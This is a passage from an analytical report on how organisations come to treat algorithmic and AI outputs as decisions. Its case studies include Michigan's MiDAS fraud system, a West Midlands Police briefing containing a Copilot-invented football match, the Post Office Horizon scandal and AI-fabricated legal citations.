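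*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which 52 software engineers, most of them junior, had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people need to find faults in generated code. Users may not notice this loss. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on knowledge work in which people given fluent assistance felt strongly that they had understood but learned the least.

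The participants in both trials were learning a skill, whereas the Polish doctors already had one. A student who never learns to spot errors and an expert who gradually stops spotting them are in a similar position as reviewers, but the evidence for the first case is much firmer. Shen and Tamkin tested their engineers soon after a single task, so their result doesn't show whether the gap would have closed with a few more weeks of ordinary work.

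## How advice becomes the decision inside an organisation

The housing office can start following its screening score more closely even if no caseworker's trust or skill changes. Managers decide how much paperwork an override needs, how many caseworkers to employ and how quickly cases must close. These choices affect how often staff accept the score, and over time they can turn it from advice into the decision.

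### Why accepting is easier than overriding

In the housing office, accepting a score takes one click, while overriding it takes a written explanation and a manager's signature. Suppose the paperwork takes 15 minutes, and the caseworker thinks correcting a wrong score is worth an hour of her time. If overriding a correct score does no harm, she should override whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 15/60, or 25%. If the queue then doubles and each minute becomes twice as valuable to her, the paperwork takes up the equivalent of 30 earlier minutes, and her threshold rises to 50%. She now relies on the tool more, accepting a score she thinks is 40% likely to be wrong, even though her trust in it hasn't changed.

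The paperwork rule alone does not explain why acceptance rises over time, because a rule in force from the first day would keep overrides low from the first day. Acceptance drifts upward when something makes overriding harder or riskier under the same rule, such as a longer queue or a colleague's reprimand.

Blame can also discourage staff from overriding a tool. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, a paper on AI in government, argues that an employee who wrongly overrides a tool takes full responsibility for ignoring it, while one who follows it into an error can cite its reliability or how hard it is to understand. This is plausible, and a whole office could learn it from one public reprimand, but Niu argues from theory and past cases and does not measure overrides in any workplace. Offices also have good reasons to ask staff to explain overrides, since a caseworker may override a score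 out of carelessness or favouritism. For high-stakes outputs, Niu proposes making staff justify approvals too, which would weaken the incentive to follow the tool but slow the work.

### Staffing and targets

Suppose the housing office receives 1,200 applications a month, and each takes 20 minutes to read. Reading them all takes 400 hours, which is all the time three caseworkers have for reading. Once staff close a third of applications on the score alone, two caseworkers can read the rest. If one caseworker then leaves, the manager has no obvious reason to replace her. The remaining two have only 267 hours a month for reading, so they cannot go back to reading every file even if they lose faith in the score.

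Targets can have the same effect. If the manager sets next year's target closing times from this year's average, the targets will be based on staff leaving a third of the files unread. A caseworker who reads everything will look slow, though nobody has told her to follow the tool.

Some evidence suggests that agencies favour results that are easy to count. Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that money saved and violations detected fit easily into a budget report, while harm prevented does not. New York's labour department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in unemployment fraud, but could not document the figure when the State Comptroller's auditors asked. This shows how a fraud-detection system can receive public credit without proof that its findings were right. It does not show that any agency cut staff because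 its employees had begun accepting a tool's outputs, so the staffing example above remains an inference.

### Drafts, rankings and the options people see

A tool can shape a decision before anyone considers the case, by writing the first draft or choosing which documents to show. A caseworker can sign a finished refusal letter in seconds, but to reach a different decision she has to read the file, work out her own reasons and write another letter.

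Niu compares this with the Ming court in China. After the Hongwu Emperor abolished the prime ministership in 1380, more documents arrived than one ruler could handle. Secretaries began attaching a draft reply to each one, and only the emperor could approve it or write his own in vermilion ink. Because there were so many documents, the draft usually became the decision.

In an earlier example, from the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers gained the power to move some reports forward and delay others. If a report of famine reached the emperor after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect that decision, even if it was accurate.

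A modern counterpart is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives a language model the few that best match the question. A lawyer who reads the resulting memo can check the cases it cites. This is worthwhile, because leading legal research tools of this kind gave false or unsupported answers roughly 17% to 33% of the time in research by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Niu. But checking the citations won't show her a contrary case that the search ranked too low to include, even if that case would have changed her mind.

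### Staff who never worked without the tool

Staff turnover can change an office's habits even if no employee changes her own. Suppose a quarter of the housing office's caseworkers leave each year and are replaced. After three years, about 42% of the original staff remain. If they still read half of the low-scoring files and the newcomers read one in ten, the office average has fallen from 50% to about 27%. Such turnover makes Anthropic's figures on Claude Code users harder to interpret, but in an office it is a real cause of drift, because applicants now deal with the newer staff.

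The original caseworkers remember forming a view before they looked at the score, but a newcomer learns the job from a manual and colleagues that start with it. She may accept the score because she knows no other way to do the job. Suchman calls this cognitive legitimacy. She has also had less practice at judging a file unaided. But newcomers could equally be more sceptical, because they have no stake in the decision to buy the tool. How turnover affects checking is an open question, which an office could answer by comparing staff by date of hire.

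### How a shortcut becomes the standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a related process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. They analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and saw the next shuttle return safely. They came to expect damage that had at first alarmed them, and they judged new damage against that expectation.

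The housing office could go through the same process. Suppose the handbook requires a caseworker to read every file before refusing an application. During a December backlog, staff refuse applications scoring below 10 without reading them, and nobody complains. In March they raise the cutoff to 15, which seems a small change. By autumn it is 30. Staff might have objected if a manager had proposed a cutoff of 30 before the backlog, but they compared each increase with their current practice rather than with the handbook.

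This changes what the group regards as proper work, which distinguishes it from the feedback loop in which a user counts unread files as correct. A caseworker may privately think the score has not improved and still close files unread because careful colleagues do the same. Niu, drawing on Vaughan, adds that staff come to see warning signs as acceptable noise when they have no formal way to dissent and repeatedly absorb problems without reporting them upwards.

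The shuttle engineers had damaged seals to examine, whereas the housing office may never hear from the people it refused. But Vaughan's case is famous because it ended in disaster. Many offices probably adopt shortcuts that do no harm, and some of their old checks may have been a waste of time. The existence of a shortcut is therefore only weak evidence of danger, though a year without problems does little to show that the shortcut is safe.

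### The verification gap

Niu calls the wider problem the "verification gap". The person who signs a decision keeps the formal authority to make it, but practical control moves to whatever selects the evidence and drafts the answer, because checking that work takes too much effort. Niu calls the right to decide *auctoritas* and the capacity to govern *potestas*. A manager who signs 200 generated refusals in an afternoon has *auctoritas* but little *potestas*.

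The gap can exist without drift if an organisation starts out with too few people to check the work. It widens when caseloads grow or staff who could have rebuilt the record leave. Niu suggests checking whether reviewers can no longer trace the evidence, whether fewer options remain at the moment of decision, and whether the result has become harder to contest. An organisation could record all three, so the idea is easier to test than the imperial comparison might suggest. The comparison is limited because a chancellor could pursue his own interests against the emperor's, whereas a housing score has no interests. Niu also accepts that modern officials often hand over control willingly in return for efficiency.

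One implication is that a highly digitised government may absorb problems internally, so that fewer AI failures become public. Niu tested this with data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. The main outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported failures, contained any incident for a country in a given year. Niu compared this with the country's score in the previous year on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which measures how extensive and sophisticated a government's digital services are. The analysis compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a steady yearly trend.

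Higher scores were associated with fewer years with an incident in the database. The estimated coefficient was −1.004 (standard error 0.498). The score runs from 0 to 1, and a rise of 0.1 was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. The margin of error runs from almost no association to one twice as large. A second model found an association in the same direction that was significant at the usual 5% level, but it could use only six of the ten countries because the other four had an incident every year or never had one. The score had no clear relation to the rate of incidents once any had become public.

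This is weak evidence, based on 80 observations from ten countries, and Niu calls it a plausibility probe. The United Nations publishes the index only every two years, so the 80 observations contain fewer than 80 separate readings of it. The two measures also differ in scope, since the database covers AI failures of many kinds, including those of private companies, while the index covers public services. A government that handles complaints quietly has no obvious way to keep a company's failure out of the newspapers.

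Even a strong association would have two possible explanations. A capable government may prevent failures or correct them early, or it may settle them out of public view. Niu acknowledges that either would leave few failures on the public record, but doubts the first explanation because Australia's automated debt scheme, Robodebt, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal both did harm for a long time in highly digitised countries before the public took much notice. These cases show that harm can go largely unnoticed for a long time, but they are known because they eventually drew attention, so they can't show how common such harm is. A government can find out by reopening a set of closed cases that nobody appealed.

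### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases automatically until August 2015. The system had gone live on October 1, 2013. The most detailed account is in *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit by five former claimants.

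The stated aim was "system-assisted" adjudication, which would make fraud decisions faster and better. Under Michigan law, fraud required an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission that led to an overpayment, so someone had to judge the claimant's intent. CSG, a contractor, had recommended automation to change an agency culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive.

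In practice, MiDAS could take a case from suspicion to collection. It compared claimants' benefits with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly figures, the system spread the quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. If a claimant earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and drew benefits for the other eight, the formula would show earnings of $500 in every week, including the eight in which she earned nothing.

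MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic contact had 10 days to answer, and the others had 14. Anyone who missed the deadline was found guilty of fraud by default. Those who answered had to choose a reason for believing they were entitled to benefits. Three of the choices, including "I needed the money", led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. The software could not establish intent. After the finding, it issued notices and demanded repayment with a penalty of two or four times the overpayment. If the claimant did not pay, it tried to collect from their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

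#### Human review and appeals

In their lawsuit, claimants initially alleged that people rarely reviewed these decisions, but later argued that the review was cursory. The evidence supports the later, weaker claim. Staff could perform every stage except generating the questionnaire, and the system recorded either an employee's name or the word "batch" for each stage. But when employees decided a case, they could apply the same if-then rules as the software, so an employee's name on a decision did not prove that anyone had asked whether the claimant meant to deceive.

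In Hyon Pak's case, an employee entered his answers to old questionnaires and opened the fraud investigations. About four hours later, "batch" moved them from awaiting a decision to closed. But one employee testified that she saw no evidence of automatic adjudication, and another swore that she had decided the claims herself. Whether or not she did, the record shows that it had become unclear who made decisions, even to people inside the agency.

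Claimants had extensive rights of appeal on paper. The federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw) lists a request for redetermination within 30 days, a hearing before an administrative law judge, a rehearing, an appeal to a state commission and review by a state court. But MiDAS examined claims going back six years, and many people had moved or stopped checking their online accounts. The emails told them only to look at their accounts and did not mention fraud. Many learned of the finding after the deadline had passed. The evidence on whether individual claimants were notified is mixed, however. Someone opened Patti Jo Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the decision, and she admitted deleting the agency's emails.

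Even a prompt appeal could fail to stop collection. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court describes how Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which intercepted his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later, the agency declared its findings void and then returned the money.

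#### The error rate and the number of people

The best-known figure for MiDAS is an error rate of 93%. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the state reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. Associated Press (2017) says the rate applies to cases the system decided automatically. Dale (2023), the agency's director, repeated the figure in a letter to the state's auditors.

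The error rate was lower, but still high, in cases with some staff involvement. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that about halfway through that review, examiners had overturned 6,872 of 14,454 such findings, or 47.5%. Human review may not be what halved the error rate, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. The automatic cases included many defaults for missed questionnaires, and examiners overturned every finding that rested on a failure to respond.

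In 72% of the staff-involved reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, so employees who approved those findings repeated the formula's mistake. Some of these claimants may still have committed fraud, because the agency reversed the findings whenever employers did not supply weekly wages, which was often. In another 15% of these reversals, the agency obtained new information. The reversal rates therefore measure how many fraud findings the agency could not support on review. They do not measure the share of all claims that MiDAS judged wrongly, because they leave out people it cleared and any fraud it missed.

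The final review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). All of them had received a penalty and none had appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of the cases, according to Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). Anyone who took the lack of appeals as a sign of accuracy would have been wrong about most of these cases.

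Counts of the people affected vary because they measure different things. A state spreadsheet in the federal case lists 67,740 people whose fraud cases involved MiDAS in some way. The agency's usual estimate of those wrongly accused is about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The extent of automation is also disputed. In 2017 the agency described more than 20,000 of roughly 50,000 cases as automatically decided, but the federal ruling puts the agency's estimate at about 14.8% of determinations. The agency may have used a narrower definition in court, but the ruling does not reconcile the figures.

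#### What the courts decided

Claimants filed a first federal suit in April 2015, four months before the agency turned off automatic decisions. Under a settlement in early 2017, the agency agreed to review past findings. In the second suit, the district court found strong evidence that the system's procedures failed "rudimentary due process requirements", but it refused to let the claimants sue as a class because they had received different notices and suffered different errors. In 2023 the appeals court granted two supervisors qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Only the questionnaires and notices were still at issue in that appeal, and the court did not decide whether they were constitutional.

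Claimants did better in the state case. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of due process under its constitution. It ruled on what the claimants alleged, before any trial of the facts. A $20 million settlement followed, and the Michigan Attorney General announced its final approval in January 2024 in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*. About 3,000 people shared the money, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Far more had been wrongly accused, but the class was limited to people from whom the state had taken money without a proper hearing.

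### What was built in and what drifted

Most of what went wrong with MiDAS was there at the launch. The appeals court found that when development began in 2011, the agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible. The program included the wage formula and the rules that treated a failure to respond as fraud. The Detroit Metro Times reports an immediate spike in fraud claims after the launch, with nearly 27,000 fraud cases by the following year. If staff had started with careful review and gradually given it up, the increase would probably have been slower.

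With MiDAS, the decision moved from staff to software, which is a clear case of function shift. But legitimacy drift requires that the system stay the same, and here the decision moved when the agency replaced its old process with a new system. Adjudication was described as "system-assisted", but the actual practice differed because of how the system was designed, and that kind of gap can exist from the first day.

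Some drift may have occurred in addition to the effects of the design. Mail often came back as undeliverable, and the agency kept sending letters to the same addresses. Managers may have come to regard returned mail as normal, as the engineers Vaughan studied did with damaged seals, or they may never have cared about it. Examiners may also have looked less closely at cases in 2015 than in 2013. The system's log could help settle whether they did, because it recorded whether a person or "batch" had moved each case. A monthly count of cases in which staff rejected the suggested finding would show whether review had weakened while the rules stayed the same. No such count appears in the court opinions.

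### Six American welfare systems

Dedyaev's study examines whether six systems moved towards support or control. They are MiDAS, New York's unemployment fraud detection, Illinois's managed care for Medicaid patients, a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a homelessness programme in Los Angeles County, and Washington state's support for young people leaving foster care. A system leans towards support if the state bears the burden of a wrong flag, for example by giving someone help they did not need. It leans towards control if the person flagged bears the burden, for example by losing benefits.

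The method is process tracing, which reconstructs a sequence of events from documents and checks whether each step left the evidence a theory predicts. Dedyaev used 52 documents to rate the systems at 14 points in time on six features:

- the match between declared and actual function
- the quality of appeals
- the system's place in law
- the position of human oversight
- the results that officials publicise
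- who pays for errors

Dedyaev concludes that movement towards control is routine, while movement back requires a court, a legislature or a scandal. Three of the six systems moved towards control. In Illinois, for instance, the law gave an algorithm more say over which health plan people received, and anyone who did not choose within 90 days had to keep the assigned plan. New York made a fraud tool from the pandemic permanent, while its appeals became harder to use. The other three systems did not move towards control, so the evidence that such movement is routine is weak. Dedyaev also picked each case to illustrate part of the theory, so the proportion cannot be generalised to other welfare systems.

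Dedyaev's account of MiDAS has more serious problems. Dedyaev rates the system as moving from support to control between its launch in 2013 and the automated findings of 2013 to 2015, but the court opinions show that the plan included automated fraud findings. Dedyaev also claims that the system took nine years to turn off, but the agency stopped automatic fraud decisions after 22 months, and most of the remaining time went on reviewing cases and winning compensation. Finally, Dedyaev traces MiDAS to the pandemic, which began more than six years after the system launched, and uses that origin to argue against crisis as an explanation for drift.

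Dedyaev expected pressure towards control in Los Angeles County but found that none of the six features moved that way in four years. California spent $24 billion on homelessness between 2018 and 2023 while the number of homeless people rose, so officials had reason to want tougher results. Dedyaev credits the programme's design, in which the state bears the consequences of mistakes, people use judgment before the model's output counts as a decision, no law ties entitlements to the model, and outsiders evaluate the results. Some of these ratings are provisional because a key experiment is still unpublished. The case is also an easy test for the theory, because the programme offers help and imposes no penalties. A fraud system that remained advisory under the same pressure would be a harder test.

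Dedyaev admits that systems in public conflict leave more documents, so quiet changes are easy to miss. Tools that stay in their original role are also easy to miss, because few people investigate them. A single researcher did all the coding. Publishing the codebook lets others repeat it, but they would still be working from cases that had attracted attention.

The Allegheny tool is a better counterexample than Los Angeles, because child-welfare screening can have serious consequences for a family. None of the tool's six features changed in nine years, despite outside audits and a national press investigation. It remained advisory, with staff using their own judgment before the final decision, and published data show how often they overrode the recommendation. The tool also kept one of its faults, the lack of an appeal against the score.

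## How outputs gain authority as they are passed on

A caseworker who follows the housing score knows that it came from a tool, but the people who later read her notes may not. Once she copies a generated statement into a file, a colleague can quote it, a manager can sign a report that repeats it, and another agency can act on it. Each of them may trust the statement more than the last reader did, although nobody has checked it and neither the statement nor the tool has changed. The standing of a single output can drift in this way even if everyone's opinion of the tool stays the same, because later readers may not know that a tool was involved.

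### From a summary to an official record

Suppose the housing office also gives its staff a text assistant. A caseworker with a 40-page application asks it whether the applicant has anywhere else to stay. It replies that she appears to have a sister who could take her in, and warns that some of the scanned pages were hard to read. One of those pages is a letter in which the sister says she has no room.

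The caseworker types "Sister can take her in" in her notes. She leaves out her question, the word "appears", the warning, and the fact that a machine wrote the answer. The note has her initials and a date on it, so a colleague will assume she read about the sister in the application. In a report to the city, her supervisor lists the applicant under "alternative accommodation available". The report doesn't mention the sister, whom someone could have telephoned, but it has a signature and the city's letterhead. A clerk then ticks the box for that category in the housing database, next to boxes that staff filled in from birth certificates and tenancy agreements. Two years later the woman applies for a council flat. An officer in another department refuses her because she had somewhere else to live, and his letter cites the database entry by number.

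Everyone in this chain had a good reason to shorten what they received, since a database has no room for 40 pages. Offices lost information this way long before AI. The caseworker could also have misread the letter herself, but then someone could have asked her what she had read. To find out where the assistant went wrong, an investigator would need the question, the scanned pages and the full reply, but the office kept only the pages.

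Checking also gets harder at each step. The caseworker could have found the sister's letter in two minutes, but the officer would have to work out which file the ticked box came from and request it from another department's archive. The verification gap between signing a decision and being able to check it can therefore widen as an output is passed on, even if every office has enough staff.

### Why copies look like confirmation

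If the officer looks further, he will find the claim in the note, the report and the database. Suppose he starts out thinking the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and a source of this kind is right 80% of the time. One source should make him 80% confident. If three such sources had reached the same answer independently, each would multiply the odds by four, giving 64 to 1, or about 98%. But the supervisor and the clerk only copied the claim, so their documents would contain it whether or not it was true. They add no evidence, and he should still be 80% confident.

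Someone who copies a claim may also check it. If the supervisor and the clerk would each have stopped one false claim in five and passed every true one, the odds would be 6.25 to 1, and the officer could be 86% confident. The documents look the same in all three situations, so he can tell which he is in only by finding out where each author got the claim.

Economists model this as an information cascade, which Bikhchandani and colleagues set out in 1992. People who see what others did before them may reasonably set aside what they know themselves. After that, more people agree, but none of them adds information. Haber's law review article *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026) adapts the idea to generative AI. In an ordinary cascade, people defer to other people's choices, but Haber argues that a professional defers to generated text because it looks authoritative, before anyone else has endorsed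 it. Other professionals then reuse any errors in it until nobody can distinguish them from real knowledge. Haber's change to the model matters mostly at the first step. The supervisor and the clerk are relying on a colleague, so they are in an ordinary cascade.

Repetition can also persuade readers who never think about how many sources a claim has. *Epistemic Destabilization* (Singh, 2025) cites psychological research in which repetition made statements seem more accurate.

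### A football match that never took place

In September 2025 West Midlands Police were planning for a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club. Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, explained to MPs in January 2026 how a false statement had entered the planning. On September 5 the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The results included a match against West Ham United that never took place. The manager emailed the results that day to the silver commander, who ran the tactical side of the operation and noted them in his plan. On September 17 the manager presented them at the first meeting of the gold group, which oversaw strategy. On October 23 the match appeared in a document for Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on event safety.

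The sentence in that document gave the competition and a date, November 9, 2023, but nothing in it indicated that it came from Copilot. Anyone could have checked it against a list of past fixtures. The force had not yet authorised staff to use AI, according to a Commons debate in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, and an organisation that has not authorised a tool is unlikely to have a place to record its use.

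*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, found that some of the material in the document had not gone through the force's system for checking intelligence, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the document.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies and traced only one, the West Ham match, to Copilot. Most of the others concerned disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. Dutch police and official Dutch reports described one Maccabi supporter in a canal, apparently thrown there by members of a pro-Palestinian group. In a letter of October 10, the gold commander wrote that "people were thrown into the river". In the later document, Maccabi fans were the ones throwing "innocent members of the public" into the river.

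Some of these errors may also have come from AI. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report, confidential evidence indicates that some key claims about Amsterdam originated in a Copilot query. The committee does not identify them all. At least one error has a human explanation. The document said 5,000 officers were on duty in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

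The force also kept no original record of what Dutch police commanders told it at a video meeting on October 1. An officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email eight days later and threw the notes away. Nobody had recorded the meeting, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

#### Whether the false match affected the ban

The advisory group decided on October 16 to allow Maccabi's fans no tickets. It received the false claim about a West Ham match in writing a week later, so the claim cannot have persuaded the group to make that decision. Cooke found that the force's spoken briefings on October 7 and 16 were largely free of the errors in its written material. But he thought the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they recommended the ban. The false claim about the match had been in the silver commander's plan since September.

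The document mattered more on October 24, when the group met again after public criticism. Its chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it" and promised a completely fresh look at the issue, but the ban stayed in place. However, Cooke attributed the force's recommendation to confirmation bias about how Maccabi fans would behave, and a correct fixture list would not have corrected that bias. The case is good evidence of how a generated error passes through an organisation, but much weaker evidence that the error changed the outcome.

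#### Who checked what

Mahmood, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that the police made a recommendation, the advisory group gave advice and the city council took the decision. This arrangement let each body assume that the one before it had done the checking. The Home Affairs Committee found that the advisory group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. The police and crime commissioner, whose job was to hold the chief constable to account, told MPs on December 1 that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted that intelligence.

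The force's denial that it had used AI also gained authority as it was passed on. On December 1 the chief constable, the force's most senior officer, told MPs that the false West Ham reference came from "social media scraping". On January 6 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He learned about Copilot on January 9 and wrote to correct the record. The committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him, though others in the force knew by January 6. It criticised him for not asking.

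He retired in January, according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has made no findings, and notices of investigation do not always lead to disciplinary proceedings. The IOPC also says the October 24 briefing underpinned the ban, which fits the second meeting but not the original decision.

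### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Institutions can also give a computer's output authority through a legal rule. The best-known example in Britain is Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu built for the Post Office. It shows how institutions protect an output's authority against evidence that the output is wrong. Horizon was not AI, and it is not a case of legitimacy drift with a fixed system, because Fujitsu corrected faults over the years and replaced the first version in 2010.

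Sub-postmasters run local branches under contract. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. The increase might have raised doubts about the software, but each conviction that relied on Horizon could also be taken as evidence that Horizon was right.

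#### How the burden of proof moved

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly (Law Society Gazette, *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*). After Parliament repealed the section, courts in England and Wales returned to a common law presumption, under which they treat a computer as having worked correctly unless there is evidence that it did not (Bentham's Gaze, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*).

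Suppose Horizon shows £10,000 missing from a branch, and the sub-postmaster says the software is wrong. Section 69 required the prosecution to offer some proof that the system was working, but under the presumption she has to produce evidence of a fault first. The records that might contain it belong to Fujitsu and the Post Office, and she may not know what to ask for. If she finds nothing, the court takes the figure as reliable, even if nobody has checked it.

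The repeal of section 69 removed only a weak safeguard. In 1993 the House of Lords had accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, without requiring a computer expert. According to Mayer Brown, civil courts had no equivalent presumption after Parliament repealed their own rule in 1995. Yet in 2007 a civil judge found against the sub-postmaster Lee Castleton and concluded that Horizon must have been working properly. Judges and juries were apparently ready to trust computer evidence even where no rule required them to.

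#### What the courts and the inquiry found

In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that its first version was "not remotely robust". It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

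In July 2025, the public inquiry published the first volume of its report, which covers the human impact and compensation. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that Post Office employees knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby also blames a combination of unreliable software and managers in denial. Calling the acceptance of outputs in such a case a mistake about accuracy leaves out the people who had information about the errors and did not pass it on.

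#### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the government acknowledged that Horizon had exposed the rule's limits. The main objection to change, which the ministry has raised, is that cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device involved was working. Thimbleby accepts that the presumption speeds up litigation.

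According to Beamish (2026), in *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, the presumption was still in place on March 10, 2026. Peers were then discussing a change through the rules of criminal procedure, and whether civil procedure should follow. The courts also have reason to be cautious about their own software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations in August 2025 that the court service had covered up a bug that lost, overwrote or hid evidence.

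### Invented citations and how far they spread

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check each other's filings, which makes courts a good place to find AI-generated errors. Haber cites a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, which listed 979 cases on March 1, 2026. Each is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI invented, usually citations to cases that do not exist. One decision may concern a dozen false citations. The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge dealt with informally. It has no total number of filings, so it cannot give an error rate, and a rising count could mean more invented material, more checking or both.

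In most of the listed cases, the error stopped when someone looked up the citation and found nothing. Occasionally an error gets further. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on two decisions that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order and the trial judge had signed it, which gave the invented decisions a judge's authority until the appeal.

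Haber's other examples are also stronger evidence that errors enter official documents than that they spread. In May 2025 a White House health commission published a report with fabricated sources, probably generated by AI. Officials first called it a formatting problem, then issued a revised version. The journal PLOS ONE retracted an article after finding 18 references that nobody could verify. In the example closest to spreading, a news site published AI-written finance articles with mathematical errors and its sister site also carried them, but the same company owned both.

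The claim that errors gain legitimacy with each reuse therefore rests mainly on argument. Haber also holds that errors become more frequent as models improve, but cites a May 2025 newspaper article, which is thin support for a general trend. The theory does not depend on that trend, because even a rare error can spread if nobody checks it. Haber proposes that regulators intervene at five stages (prevention, containment, control, mitigation and resilience), so that a mistake that gets past the first user can still be stopped later. To test whether errors gain legitimacy with reuse, researchers could place the same false statement in a chatbot reply, a signed note and an official report, and compare how often readers check it.

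Singh is concerned with whole systems of checking, such as peer review and the courts, and proposes three mechanisms. In "epistemic inflation", AI helps people produce claims faster than reviewers can examine them. In "recursive drift", people and models keep reusing generated text, so that its phrases and arguments converge and lose their connection to evidence. In "validator fatigue", overloaded reviewers stop tracing claims to their sources and judge by format, fluency and the number of citations. Singh expresses fatigue as

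*F* = *L* / (*A* × *Q*)

where *L* is the load of recycled material, *A* is the reviewers' attention and *Q* is their ability to tell sound claims from unsound ones. If the housing supervisor receives twice as many generated reports and has the same attention and ability as before, *F* doubles. Singh expects her to start taking shortcuts once it passes a threshold that differs between fields.

Singh also proposes a warning sign, *R* = d*C*/d*t* − d*V*/d*t*, the growth in checking capacity minus the growth in the volume of material. If *R* stays below zero, checking is on course to fail. But a negative *R* means only that spare capacity is shrinking, and does not indicate how much remains. If an office can check 1,000 reports a month and receives 200, rising by 20 each month, *R* is −20, but the office will not run out of spare capacity for 40 months.

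Singh analyses no new data and leaves testing the theory to later work. The cited evidence supports some parts of the theory better than others. Experiments support the claim that repetition affects belief, and other researchers have found that models trained on generated text produce less varied output. The second finding is not evidence of legitimacy drift, because retraining changes the model. The most important prediction for a fixed system is that overloaded reviewers pass more false claims on to readers who take them as verified. Singh proposes a way to measure this effect but reports no results.

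## How trust falls while the model stays the same

Acceptance can also fall while a system stays the same. Suppose a housing caseworker uses a tool whose scores are right nine times in ten. She discovers that a family nearly lost its flat because of a wrong score, and she ignores the tool for the rest of the year, although its accuracy has not changed.

Whether she is making a mistake depends on what she does instead. If she is wrong 15% of the time when she works alone, ignoring the tool raises her errors from 100 to 150 in every 1,000 cases. If she is wrong only 5% of the time, she should have stopped following the tool sooner. She may also have good reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, the city's rules may never have allowed the office to refuse people based on a score.

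### After a visible error

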